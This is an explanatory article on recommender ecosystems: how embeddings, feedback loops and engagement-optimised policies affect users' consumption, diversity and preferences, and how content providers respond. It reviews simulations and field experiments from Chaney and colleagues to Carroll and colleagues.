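# Recommender ecosystems: how recommendation policies shape users and content providers over time

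## Users, providers and the recommender as one system

A recommender system is software that picks the few items each person sees from a collection too large to browse. Online shops use such systems for products, streaming services for songs and films, and social networks for posts. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) defines three parties: the consumers, or users, who receive the recommendations; the providers, who supply or otherwise stand behind the recommended items; and the system, the organisation that runs the platform and matches users with providers. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) treats the same three as the core parties in any evaluation of a recommender. On a video platform, they are the viewers, the channels and the company. A provider who makes the content is called a creator. Researchers use the term "recommender ecosystem" when they study these parties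 together, including how they affect one another through the recommendations.

Such effects appear in ordinary recommendations. YouTube says that in 2008 it ranked videos by popularity on a single "Trending" page, so someone who mostly watched cooking videos might be shown sports and music. The present system compares each viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. In a company example quoted by Social Media Today, the system finds that fans of the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, and suggests it to a tennis fan who never asked for it. That suggestion depends on other viewers having watched jazz, the platform having kept a record of it, and someone still uploading jazz. According to YouTube's help pages, the system uses over 80 billion signals, including watch histories, searches, likes, dislikes and survey answers.

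### Embeddings, match scores and the myopic policy

To compare so many viewers with so many videos, a platform turns both into lists of numbers. Such a list is an embedding. It places a user or an item in a shared space, so that closeness stands for a good match. Google's *Candidate generation overview*, part of a course on recommenders, lists three common measures of closeness: the distance between two points, the cosine of the angle between them, and the dot product. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

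u · i = u₁i₁ + u₂i₂ + … + uₖiₖ

In an invented example, a vector with two entries describes each viewer and item, the first entry for sport and the second for music. A viewer at (0.9, 0.4) and a tennis clip at (1.0, 0.1) have a match score of 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94. A jazz concert at (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54 for the same viewer, so the recommender ranks the tennis clip first.

In a real system, nobody chooses what each entry means. Training adjusts all the numbers together until the scores fit the recorded behaviour of all users. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) reports that embeddings typically have between 20 and 100 entries in the models that came to dominate during the Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that opened in 2006. Today's standard design is the "two-tower" model, in which one neural network computes the user's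 embedding and another computes the item's. The final step is still typically a dot product.

A video can get a high dot product because its embedding is long, as well as because it points in nearly the same direction as the viewer's. In the example, a hit music video at (0.8, 1.6) would score 1.36, ahead of the tennis clip, although it is a worse match by angle. According to Google's course, popular YouTube videos tend to have long embeddings and can end up dominating the recommendations. What other people watch therefore affects this viewer's scores even before anyone's tastes or any provider's plans change.

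The simplest recommendation policy shows each user the item with the highest score. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that this policy is myopic, because it maximises only the immediate match, and local, because it ignores how serving one user affects the others. A policy can be local without being myopic. For example, YouTube tells creators that its system aims to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction, a goal that a platform could pursue separately for each viewer. In 2023, Boutilier and colleagues thought that few, if any, large platforms optimised across the whole ecosystem.

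### When users can be served separately

To show what it would take for the myopic policy to be the right one, Boutilier and colleagues describe a deliberately unrealistic recommender that is omniscient, omnipotent and benevolent.

Omniscience here means that the embeddings are perfect. The scores contain no error that more data could remove, users' preferences do not change, and the scores are right even for new items unlike anything now on the platform. If the set of items is also fixed, the myopic policy maximises user welfare. User welfare is the total or average benefit that users get from what they consume, which in this model is the sum of their match scores. Each user's score depends only on the item that user receives, so maximising each score separately, as the myopic policy does, maximises the sum.

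The proof fails once a term depends on what the recommender did earlier, to this user or to anyone else. Real scores depend on this because they are estimated from feedback, and users give feedback only on what they have been shown. A platform that always shows its current best guess may therefore never find out where the guess is wrong. The remedy is exploration, which means showing items that do not have the best predicted match in order to learn about them or give them a chance. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes exploration that introduces a user to something new from exploration that makes fresh or little-seen items discoverable. Either kind can give one user a worse match while improving recommendations for others. In *Recommender Ecosystems* (2024), a shorter version of their paper, Boutilier and his co-authors note that the value of an exploratory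 recommendation to one user may depend on how much it improves the estimates for others.

This affects new items most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, argue that looking for the best item for a user can hide the right audience for a new item, so they look for the best users for the item instead. At Pinterest, where people save images to themed boards, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, found that the matching models relied on links to those boards. Much new content had few such links, and established providers were pulling ahead of newcomers as a result. Their remedy, introduced in stages since 2024, raised the number of times users saw fresh content by 350%. To measure the value of fresh content, they compared users who received only old content with users who also received new content, removing an equal amount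 at random from the second group's pool so that its size gave no advantage. The short-term loss from exploring was smaller than the long-term gain in user retention.

Omnipotence is the power to move any creator to any point in the embedding space, which means having any creator make any kind of content. Even with perfect knowledge, a recommender with this power can no longer treat users one at a time. Suppose four viewers sit at points 0, 1, 5 and 6 on a line, and each viewer's loss is the distance to the nearest video. Two creators stand at 0 and 1. The losses are 0, 0, 4 and 5, nine in total. If the recommender moves the second creator to 5, the losses become 0, 1, 0 and 1, two in total. The viewer at 1 is worse off and the viewers at 5 and 6 are much better off, a trade the recommender can find only by considering the viewers together. Boutilier and colleagues identify the general task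 as a facility location problem, like deciding where to put a city's fire stations, in which the best place for each facility depends on where the others are.

No platform has this power. Creators have their own skills, costs, interests and beliefs, and some leave. Suppose the second creator in the example wants as many viewers as possible, and the platform shows everyone the nearest video. At 5 this creator has two viewers, but moving back to 1 would bring three. So the arrangement that is best for viewers is not an equilibrium, meaning a state that persists. In models where providers choose their content, a state persists when no provider gains by changing alone. In models where providers only stay or leave, it persists when the set of active providers no longer changes.

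When a video fails, its creator usually cannot tell whether nobody wants that kind of video, this one was poor, or too many rivals offer the same thing. Each cause calls for a different response. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the platform has much better information on all of this but shares very little of it with creators.

The stylised recommender is also assumed to be benevolent, in the sense that it maximises the sum of match scores. Its inventors acknowledge three problems with this objective. The sum does not depend on who gets the benefit, and it leaves out what creators gain and give up. It also values each item separately, so a music service that followed it literally would play a user's favourite song on repeat forever. Other models define welfare differently. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), for instance, defines it as the expected quality of the recommended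 content, where an item's quality is the same for every user. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a claim that it "raises welfare" means little without a definition of welfare. How to weigh users against each other and against providers is a question for social choice theory and mechanism design.

### The system as a state that moves

Putting the dropped assumptions back together requires a model in which everything can change. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, and De Pasquale and colleagues both describe the ecosystem as a set of coupled dynamical systems, one for each party. Each has an internal state, a rule that updates the state, and outputs that feed into the others. In simplified form, the state at time t consists of the users' preferences Pₜ, the providers' content Cₜ and the trained model Mₜ.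 One round then goes as follows:

- The policy chooses recommendations for all users from the model and the available content: rₜ = π(Mₜ, Cₜ).
- Users respond: yₜ = g(Pₜ, Cₜ, rₜ).
- Preferences move: Pₜ₊₁ = f(Pₜ, rₜ).
- Providers react to the audience they got: Cₜ₊₁ = h(Cₜ, rₜ, yₜ).
- The platform retrains the model on the new records: Mₜ₊₁ = T(Mₜ, rₜ, yₜ).

The symbols rₜ and yₜ stand for everyone's recommendations and responses, so users can affect one another. If a few hundred people finish a new jazz clip on Monday, retraining changes the clip's embedding, and on Tuesday the tennis fan has a different score for it without having done anything. If the tennis fan and other users like the clip, its maker may upload more. The myopic policy is one possible choice of π, but it accounts only for the match in the current round. Dean and colleagues observe that two-tower models implicitly treat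 both preferences and content as fixed, which amounts to leaving out the third and fourth lines.

A feedback loop runs through the second and fifth lines. Recommendations shape behaviour, and the recorded behaviour trains the next recommendations. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) defines the loop in much the same way and treats it as automatic in any recommender trained on user interactions. The loop can run even if nobody's tastes change. Dean and colleagues insist on distinguishing a change in the platform's embedding of a person from a change in the person. When someone's feed fills up with jazz, they may have come to like jazz, or the platform may only have changed its estimate of their tastes.

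In one example, the change in the person is boredom. A viewer's attention span x follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + q, where q is the quality of the recommended video, and watch time is q times x. With quality constant at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality then drops to 0.5, watch time halves to 1 in the first round. Over later rounds, attention falls towards 1 and watch time towards 0.5, a quarter of its original level. Measuring only the first round would miss a third of the eventual loss in watch time.

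A field experiment suggests that small changes to recommendations can increase how much people use a platform. In spring 2022, a short-video platform tried to get users to go to bed by boosting clips, between 1 and 5 a.m., in which celebrities told viewers to rest. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%, and that use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The boost had changed only about 0.25% of the videos recommended to the treated users. They argue that the recommender had underestimated users' interest in celebrity content, and that it gave such content more weight after users responded to the clips. They infer this from how feeds changed across categories because they did not observe the retraining itself, and they cannot fully rule out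 that the clips simply made people like the platform more. They also warn that treated users' data may have altered the feeds of untreated users, because the two groups share one model. They expect this spillover to be small because only a tenth of users were treated, but they did not measure it.

There are, then, several channels through which one user's recommendations can come to matter for another:

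- **Shared training data.** One user's clicks change the scores of items for everybody.
- **Changing preferences.** What people see alters what they like, and so alters the behaviour from which the model predicts for others.
- **Providers leaving.** A provider whose audience is too small may quit, and the users who liked that provider best lose their best match.
- **Providers changing what they make.** Creators move towards whatever the policy rewards, which changes the choice open to all users.
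- **Providers changing how much they make.** When a large platform reserved a slot for fresh content in a month-long test, providers uploaded more, as *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports, and Gudmundsson and colleagues have since found a more diverse set of providers at Pinterest after a similar effort.

### Where the research came from

Recommender research began by focusing on individual users. Early methods, from the late 1990s, recommended items similar to a user's past choices or items that similar users had chosen. Researchers in human-computer interaction cared about trust and pleasant surprise as well as accuracy. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, the Netflix Prize shifted much of the effort towards predicting ratings on a fixed set of test data. Fixed data cannot show how users or providers would have reacted to different recommendations.

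Researchers brought providers into their models through game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In 2011, Ghosh and McAfee modelled the effort that creators put into quality, and *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) applied game theory to recommenders. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own interests, dates back to Leonid Hurwicz's work of 1960, but Boutilier and colleagues found in 2023 that it had played at best a minor role in recommender design. Research on changing preferences developed independently of this work, using tools from control theory and psychology. When Dean and colleagues surveyed the field's models in 2024, models of viewers were still largely separate from models of creators.

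## How a recommender that learns from its own recommendations changes what people consume

One user's recommendations can affect another's through shared training data, even when users' tastes and providers' plans stay fixed. This explanation therefore requires fewer assumptions than any other for how recommendations to one user affect those to another.

In each cycle, a recommender shows items, records what people choose, and retrains on those records. The problem is that the records mix what people like with what they had a chance to see. Suppose half of all listeners enjoy song A, half enjoy song B, and people play any song they enjoy when a platform shows it to them. If the platform shows A to 90 people and B to 10, it will record about 45 plays of A and 5 of B. A model that only counts plays will rate A nine times as highly as B. After retraining, the platform may show A to everyone,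 and it will then collect no more data that could correct its rating of B.

Dividing plays by showings would reveal the mistake, since both songs were played 50% of the times they were shown. This works because the platform in the example picked listeners for each song without regard to taste. A real recommender shows A mainly to people it expects to like A, so tastes and exposure are much harder to separate. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this problem algorithmic confounding and simulate what happens when a platform ignores it.

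### A simulated community of 100 users

In the simulation, the utility V that a user gets from an item has two parts:

V = P + Q

P is the part the user can foresee, and Q is the part the user learns only by consuming the item. The platform observes neither. Each user has a vector of tastes and each item has a vector of attributes, both with 20 entries, and V equals their dot product on average. These vectors never change, so any change in behaviour comes from what the platform shows.

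At every step, each user consumes one item and never returns to it. The user picks the item with the highest value of P × n^(−0.8), where P is the utility the user foresees and n is the item's place in the recommended list. A user will therefore choose the tenth item over the first only if its foreseen utility is more than 6.3 times as high. Users foresee 98% of an item's utility on average, so the recommendations give them little new information about the items and influence their choices mainly through the order of the list.

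Chaney and her co-authors compared six ways of ordering items. A popularity algorithm ranks items by how many people have consumed them. Content filtering matches an item's tags with a user's profile, matrix factorisation learns embeddings from past choices, and social filtering favours what a user's contacts have consumed. A random order and an "ideal" recommender, which ranks items by their true utility to the user, serve as benchmarks.

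Each algorithm ran under two schedules. With single training, the community received random new items for 50 steps, the algorithm trained once, and 50 more steps followed. With repeated training, the random phase lasted 10 steps and the algorithm retrained at each of the next 90. Both schedules total 100 steps, but the paper also gives a simulation's length as 1,000 intervals. That figure is probably the number of items, since ten new ones arrive at each step. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a simulation tool and uses it to repeat the study, has 100 steps and 1,000 items.

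The main outcome is homogenisation, a growing overlap between what different users consume. Chaney and colleagues measure it with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two users have both consumed by the number that either has consumed. If one person has bought tea and coffee and another has bought coffee and jam, the index is 1/3. They pair each user with the person the algorithm treats as most similar and calculate the pair's index. They then subtract the index the same pair would have under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent.

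When the algorithms were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, every algorithm except the random order pushed overlap above that level, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random to see whether the whole community was becoming more alike. Popularity ranking had the largest effect, followed by matrix factorisation and social filtering. Content filtering had the smallest effect but still exceeded the ideal level.

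The losses were unequal. Users who got less utility, relative to what ideal recommendations would have given them, tended to overlap more with their nearest neighbour. The paper suggests that a model with few dimensions captures unusual tastes badly, so it steers people who have them towards what others choose. This correlation across simulated users does not show that the overlap caused the loss, but the unequal losses show how an average can hide a group that the recommender serves poorly.

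The contrast between the two schedules is weaker evidence about retraining than it looks, because the schedules differ in other ways. The repeatedly trained algorithms started with a fifth as much random data and were active for 90 steps instead of 50. An algorithm trained once also cannot recommend items that appeared after its training, so its users gradually use up its best suggestions and turn to those newer items. This may explain some of the return to the ideal level.

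The choice of pairs matters even more. *T-RECS*, with 400 trials for each algorithm, gave results similar to the original ones. However, *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) reports that an early version of that replication paired users by their true tastes. This change to one line among hundreds in the code reversed the finding for matrix factorisation and content filtering, which now homogenised users less than the ideal recommender did. A likely reason is that an algorithm gives similar lists to users whose tastes it estimates to be similar, so pairing users by those estimates selects the pairs whose lists are most likely to overlap. Pairing them by true taste does the same for the ideal recommender. Random pairing avoids this problem, so its result is the better evidence that the algorithms made the community as a whole more alike than its tastes required.

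### The diversity paradox

Overlap between users is a poor measure of how varied each person's own consumption is. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* with four users who consume items A, B, C and D respectively. A recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but the community consumes two instead of four, and the Jaccard index for every pair of users has risen from 0 to 1. Researchers call this combination of rising individual diversity and falling collective diversity the diversity paradox.

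In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) looked for the paradox in simulated shopping based on real Amazon purchase histories. The same team added listening histories from the music site Last.fm in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (February 2026). After filtering, that paper's data covered 1,021 Amazon customers with 1,448 kinds of product, such as coffee, and 366 Last.fm users with 9,254 artists.

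Each simulation starts from six months of real data. It then covers two years, in which every user is active on the same days and consumes the same number of items as in reality. For each item, the user picks from a list of 20 recommendations with probability η, the adoption rate. Otherwise the user picks from a separate set of items according to a model of how people choose without recommendations. At the end of each month, the algorithm retrains on the simulated behaviour. The team ran each of eight algorithms five times at each adoption rate (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1).

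They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. For n items consumed w₁, …, wₙ times, with an average of w̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2n²w̄)

If a shop sells four products ten times each, all the differences are zero, so G is 0. If one product accounts for all 40 sales, G is 240/320 = 0.75, and the maximum approaches 1 as the catalogue grows. The collective Gini applies the formula to total sales of every item. The individual Gini applies it to one person's purchases, counting only items that person has bought. Someone who has bought coffee eight times, tea once and batteries once has an individual Gini of 0.47. If they had bought the same items four, three and three times, it would be 0.07. The team interprets a higher Gini as lower diversity.

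On Amazon, collective diversity generally fell as adoption rose. SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for broad patterns in the network linking users and items, produced the largest reported change. At the end of the two years, its collective Gini was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In an illustrative sample of products under SpectralCF, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2. Every other product sold less, with electrical outlets falling the most, by 86%. For SpectralCF and two other algorithms, BPR and DCN-V2, the average Jaccard index between users more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption.

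The changes on Last.fm were much smaller. The Jaccard index rose by 15% at most, and it fell slightly with ItemKNN, which recommends items that tend to share the same consumers. The 2025 study had already found large differences between algorithms on Amazon data alone. Full adoption raised user similarity by 110% with LightGCN, which spreads information through the network of users and items, and lowered it by as much as 33% with NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven recommenders tested, so a platform can predict choices well without making its users more alike.

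Some of the concentration may have been present before the loop began. When the team tested the algorithms on the initial Amazon data, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the catalogue, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 recommended 4.1% and BPR 7.5%, whereas ItemKNN recommended 61%. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR thus recommended the fewest items at the start and later homogenised users the most. On Last.fm, where SpectralCF covered 57% of the catalogue, it left the distribution of listeners across artists almost unchanged. Separating the effect of retraining from that of a narrow algorithm would require running the same algorithm with and without retraining, which neither paper does. Barlacchi and colleagues name the frequency of retraining as a subject for later work.

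### Individual diversity across adoption rates and over time

The two papers disagree about whether the feedback loop makes individual consumption more diverse. The 2025 study found that the individual Gini at the end of the simulation was lower when adoption was higher, by 11% with LightGCN and 35% with NeuMF, and concluded that it does. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* found the same pattern, strongly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon, but calls the gain in diversity illusory. When the adoption rate was held fixed, the individual Gini rose steadily over the 24 months in both datasets, with every algorithm.

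Both can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the average individual Gini rises over two years from 0.40 to 0.60 when nobody follows recommendations, and from 0.30 to 0.50 when everybody does. Comparing the end points shows more diversity with recommendations (0.50 against 0.60), but tracking either group over time shows diversity falling, because the Gini rises by 0.20 in both.

Comparing adoption rates shows the effect of recommendations better than tracking change over time, because it compares the same users, active on the same days, with and without recommendations. A change over time shows the recommender's effect only if it would not have happened anyway, and here it apparently would have. The paper reports that individual diversity falls at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows a recommendation and the recommender therefore cannot be the cause.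 The decline is also similar across adoption rates, so there is no sign that following recommendations speeds it up.

Something else in the simulation must therefore contribute, and there are two candidates. One is the model of unaided choice, which has its own feedback loop because the team refits it every month to the behaviour it has produced. It draws 40% of a user's options from globally popular items, 40% from the user's own past items and 20% from unfamiliar ones. The weight it gives to popularity also grows with the user's own Gini, so a person whose consumption has become uneven is more likely to choose popular items.

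Another possible explanation is how consumption is counted. The individual Gini appears to use each person's whole history up to that month, so it can rise even when habits stay the same. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every month along with one product they have never bought before. After the first month, the counts are 1 and 1, and the Gini is 0. After a year, the counts are 12 for coffee and 1 for each of twelve other products, and the Gini is 0.42. After two years it is 0.46. Although the shopper's routine hasn't changed, the rising Gini would suggest a loss of diversity that is fast at first and then levels off, much like the curve for Last.fm.

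At full adoption, the simulations do not use the model of unaided choice, so the rise in the Gini must come from the recommender, the way purchases are counted, or both. Calculating the Gini separately for each month's purchases would help distinguish these causes. Without that calculation, the simulations do not establish that the loop narrows individual consumption over time.

The apparent gain from higher adoption also doesn't necessarily mean that people consume a wider range of items, because the individual Gini measures how evenly they spread their consumption over items they have already tried. A person who buys nothing but coffee has a Gini of 0, the same as someone who buys fifty products once each. At full adoption, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular items, yet individual consumption still counted as more diverse. On Last.fm, the team attributes SpectralCF's gain to people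 dividing their attention differently among artists they already listened to.

### Field experiments on diversity

Experiments on real platforms have also produced conflicting results, partly because they compare recommendations with different alternatives. In a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a retail site, collaborative filtering, which learns from the choices of similar users, reduced collective diversity. Barlacchi and colleagues note that their 2025 results agree with this earlier finding. Holtz and colleagues describe the effect on individual diversity as neutral to positive. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, by contrast, personalised recommendations made both searches and sales more diverse across customers, according to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024). The Wayfair experiment compared them with a list of popular products, and almost any personalisation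 will spread demand over more items than showing everyone the same bestsellers.

The same applies to the Spotify experiment that Holtz and colleagues analysed. For two weeks in spring 2019, about 850,000 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service saw a shelf of ten podcasts to try. One group got personal suggestions based on their music listening, and the other got the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personal suggestions raised the number of streams by 28.90% and made consumption across users 5.96% more diverse. Among people who streamed anything, however, the average person's listening was 11.51% less diverse. This combination is the reverse of the diversity paradox.

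The paper acknowledges that the figure for individuals is not a causal effect, because the personalised recommendations changed who was listening by drawing in people who would otherwise have streamed no podcasts. These newcomers streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average, too few for their consumption to be very diverse, so they may account for part of the lower average diversity. Spotify also calculated all the recommendations before the test and did not update them, so the experiment measured personalisation without retraining.

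In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) report a later, much larger experiment on what happens as a recommender improves. It covered 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was before the test, while the other received every improvement Netflix introduced. The improvements reduced the concentration of plays by 1.2%, on an index that sums each title's squared share. They also raised the number of different titles played per subscriber by 1.2% and total viewing time by 0.37%.

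The shift was from the top 5% of titles to those in the middle, and the less popular half of the catalogue gained little. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests popular titles whenever it has too little data to identify a better match. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it does this less often. Titles in the middle benefit most because they have enough viewers to learn from but do not yet reach everyone who would like them. None of the changes to the algorithm was meant to promote less popular titles, so Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, attribute the dispersal to better matching. The experiment varied the quality of the algorithm rather than the number of times it had learned from its own output, so it does not contradict Chaney and colleagues. It shows that a mature recommender can keep changing without concentrating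 demand further.

In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) randomly assigned 2.1 million users of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media platform, to articles chosen by an algorithm, articles shared by their contacts, or shared articles with the contacts' endorsements hidden. They counted an article as novel if the user had not clicked on anything about its topic in the previous month. Users were about 1.3% more likely to see novel articles when the articles came from contacts, but the articles they clicked were 2.8% more likely to be novel under the algorithm than under sharing without endorsements.

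Users in all three groups preferred familiar topics, and their odds of clicking roughly halved when a topic was new. The algorithm offered slightly fewer unfamiliar articles, but users were more willing to open the ones it chose. The true differences may be larger, because WeChat switched to algorithmic articles whenever a user had read everything that contacts had shared. The experiment lasted only two weeks, and Huang and colleagues measured novelty against clicks made before it began, so their main comparison cannot show whether a person's range of topics narrows as the algorithm keeps learning.

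### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo, Yao and Zhang come closer to observing the feedback loop itself. They studied a short-video platform that briefly boosted clips of celebrities telling people to go to bed. The effects outlasted the campaign, so the researchers could look for signs that the recommender had learned from it.

The platform boosted the clips by adding a constant to their ranking score at night, and it stopped doing so for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. During the campaign week, 18.5% of the treated group and 2.3% of the control group received a clip, so the 14.75% rise in late-night use is an average over a group in which most people never received one. For users who saw a clip only because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate an increase of 93%, even though the video was under 30 seconds long and asked them to stop watching. Eight weeks later, the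 treated group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Total use rose by only about 1%, and that effect disappeared after the sixth week.

Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated users' interest in celebrities. A user who is shown few celebrity videos produces little data that could correct the estimate, and weak signs of interest don't change the policy, which stays in what Luo and colleagues call an inaction zone. A strong response to a boosted clip can move the policy out of that zone, so that the feedback loop that had preserved the error begins to correct it. They call this forced exploration. In the example of the two songs, it amounts to making the platform play B to more people.

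The mix of recommended videos gives this account some support. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos had a 0.58% larger share of treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and games had a 3.89% larger share. Across 38 categories, those that had appeared most often alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. We would expect this if the recommender had updated its estimate of these users' interests, although it is odd that celebrity videos, the category most directly involved, gained less than games.

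The paper examines several other explanations. If the clips had only been persuasive, novel or eye-catching, their effect should have faded quickly and extended little beyond the clips themselves. Habit should have led people to repeat their earlier viewing, but the mix of categories changed. Users became more willing to play recommended videos in almost all categories, with no clear link to celebrity content. Advertising is a more plausible explanation than the others, because the clips may have made viewers want more celebrity content, but its effect should have appeared mainly in categories related to celebrities. A stronger general attachment to the app would fit the broad increase better, but it should also have increased live-stream viewing, which did not change.

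Another of their tests gives only weak support for the mechanism, which predicts the largest change for users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had some but inconclusive evidence of their interest. The estimates peak in the middle groups, at 1.1% and 1.7%, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

A change in when people watch could also explain part of the result. The platform's scores take the time of day into account, so if the campaign week left some users with a habit of watching at night, their feeds might contain more games for that reason alone. The lasting change would then have started with the users rather than the recommender. To distinguish these explanations, a platform could repeat the campaign and keep the responses of half the treated users out of the training data. If late-night use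 stayed high in that half as well, learning by the recommender could not be the main cause.

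## How recommendations change users, and how users respond

The sleep-reminder experiment left open whether the recommender had revised its estimates or users had formed new habits. Most records of behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. If a listener starts playing more jazz, the platform may have offered more of it, the listener may have come to like it more, or the listener may be playing it in the hope that the platform will recommend less pop next week. Play counts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

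Experiments can separate these explanations. A platform can rule out a change in the available songs by offering a listener the same songs at two different times. To detect steering, researchers can keep the songs fixed and vary only what listeners believe about how the recommender uses their behaviour. Listeners who play songs purely for enjoyment should choose the same songs whatever they believe about the recommender.

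A listener who starts choosing differently from the same songs may only have discovered a taste they already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, models people who learn what they like by trying things. How much they learn depends on how the things they have tried vary together. Someone who has heard only slow piano jazz, and disliked it, can't tell whether they dislike jazz, pianos or slow music. In the model, people learn the most about their preferences by trying one good at a time, while other patterns of exposure can allow a mistaken belief to persist.

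### A model of changing tastes

The standard model borrows an idea from research on opinions called biased assimilation: people move towards material they already agree with and away from material they disagree with. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, apply it to recommenders. A vector pₜ represents the user's tastes at time t, and qₜ represents the recommended item. Both have length 1, so their dot product, the match, runs from −1 for strong dislike to 1 for a perfect fit. After the user consumes the item, the tastes become

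pₜ₊₁ ∝ pₜ + η (pₜ · qₜ) qₜ

where η measures how easily the user is swayed, and ∝ means that the model rescales the result to length 1.

Suppose η is 0.5 and the platform keeps recommending one item, whose match with the user starts at 0.6. The match rises to 0.75 after one recommendation, 0.86 after two and 0.98 after five. Had it started at −0.6, it would have fallen towards −1 at the same pace. In general, if aₜ is the match after t recommendations of the same item,

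1/aₜ² − 1 = (1/a₀² − 1) / (1 + η)^(2t)

The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the match always ends at 1 or −1, depending on its original sign.

This makes high ratings easy to achieve, because the platform only has to find something the user mildly likes and keep recommending it. In the example, the platform loses about 0.92 in total compared with a perfect match in every round, however long it continues. High ratings therefore don't show that the platform found what originally suited the user. If each user repeatedly receives the closest available item, users near the same item also lose the differences between their tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. This goes further than homogenisation because people's tastes converge as well as what they consume.

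Dean and Morgenstern propose the alternative goal of keeping preferences stationary, which they score by the match between a user's present and initial tastes, pₜ · p₀. Always recommending the item closest to the initial tastes fails because the user's tastes drift towards that item. Choosing items at random can work better. For example, if a user's initial tastes lie midway between two items less than 90 degrees apart, randomly showing each item half the time can keep the tastes near that midpoint. Their guarantee for this approach requires a varied enough set of items and a user who becomes less impressionable over time.

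The paper contains no data on users. It cites polarisation, radicalisation, "rabbit holes" and boredom as evidence that content changes preferences. Boredom is a reason to doubt that preferences are fixed, but it goes against the paper's rule that they move towards whatever people already like, because a bored user likes an item less after seeing more of it. Polarised viewing could come from a change in what users are offered rather than in what they prefer. The evidence is therefore stronger for the general claim that preferences can change than for this rule.

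### Why training for long-run engagement can reward changing people

Suppose a viewer with varied tastes watches for 6 minutes per visit, but would watch for 9 as a fan of one genre. A platform could spend three visits building up that taste, during which the viewer watches for only 4 minutes each time, and then serve the genre for seven more visits. The viewer would watch for 75 minutes over the ten visits, compared with 60 if the platform had kept serving their existing tastes. A myopic policy, which maximises watch time on each visit separately, would not start down this path because the first visit yields 4 minutes instead of 6. Training that rewards total watch time over ten visits would favour it, even if nobody at the company intended to change viewers' tastes.

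Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy than others: a platform may have more content that suits them, and strong tastes can produce more engagement than lukewarm ones. A myopic policy can also shift tastes, but only as a side effect.

To foresee such shifts, a platform needs a model of how its users change. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that researchers either take such models from existing literature or learn them from data. Carroll and colleagues learn theirs by training a neural network on past lists of recommendations and the choices users made from them. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed rule for how people choose turns those preferences into a predicted choice. The platform can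 use this model to simulate a new policy before launching it. At each step, the policy makes a list, the network predicts the user's choice, and the simulation adds that choice to the history for the next step.

Deciding which shifts are harmful is harder, so the paper defines two kinds of "safe" preferences: the user's initial preferences, and those the user would have developed under random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. For each policy, the team calculates how much the chosen items would have pleased the user under each set of preferences. It then adds both scores, with equal weight, to ordinary engagement to form the training objective.

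They tested this on simulated users whose choices were more predictable in some regions of the preference space, so a recommender could gain by moving users there. The scores below are totals over each simulated user's history.

| Policy | Judged by current tastes | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
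| Long-run engagement with both safe scores added | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Training only for long-run engagement made users happiest by their own later standards, but with recommendations their earlier selves would have found worthless. Adding the safe scores reversed this. Engagement fell by 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

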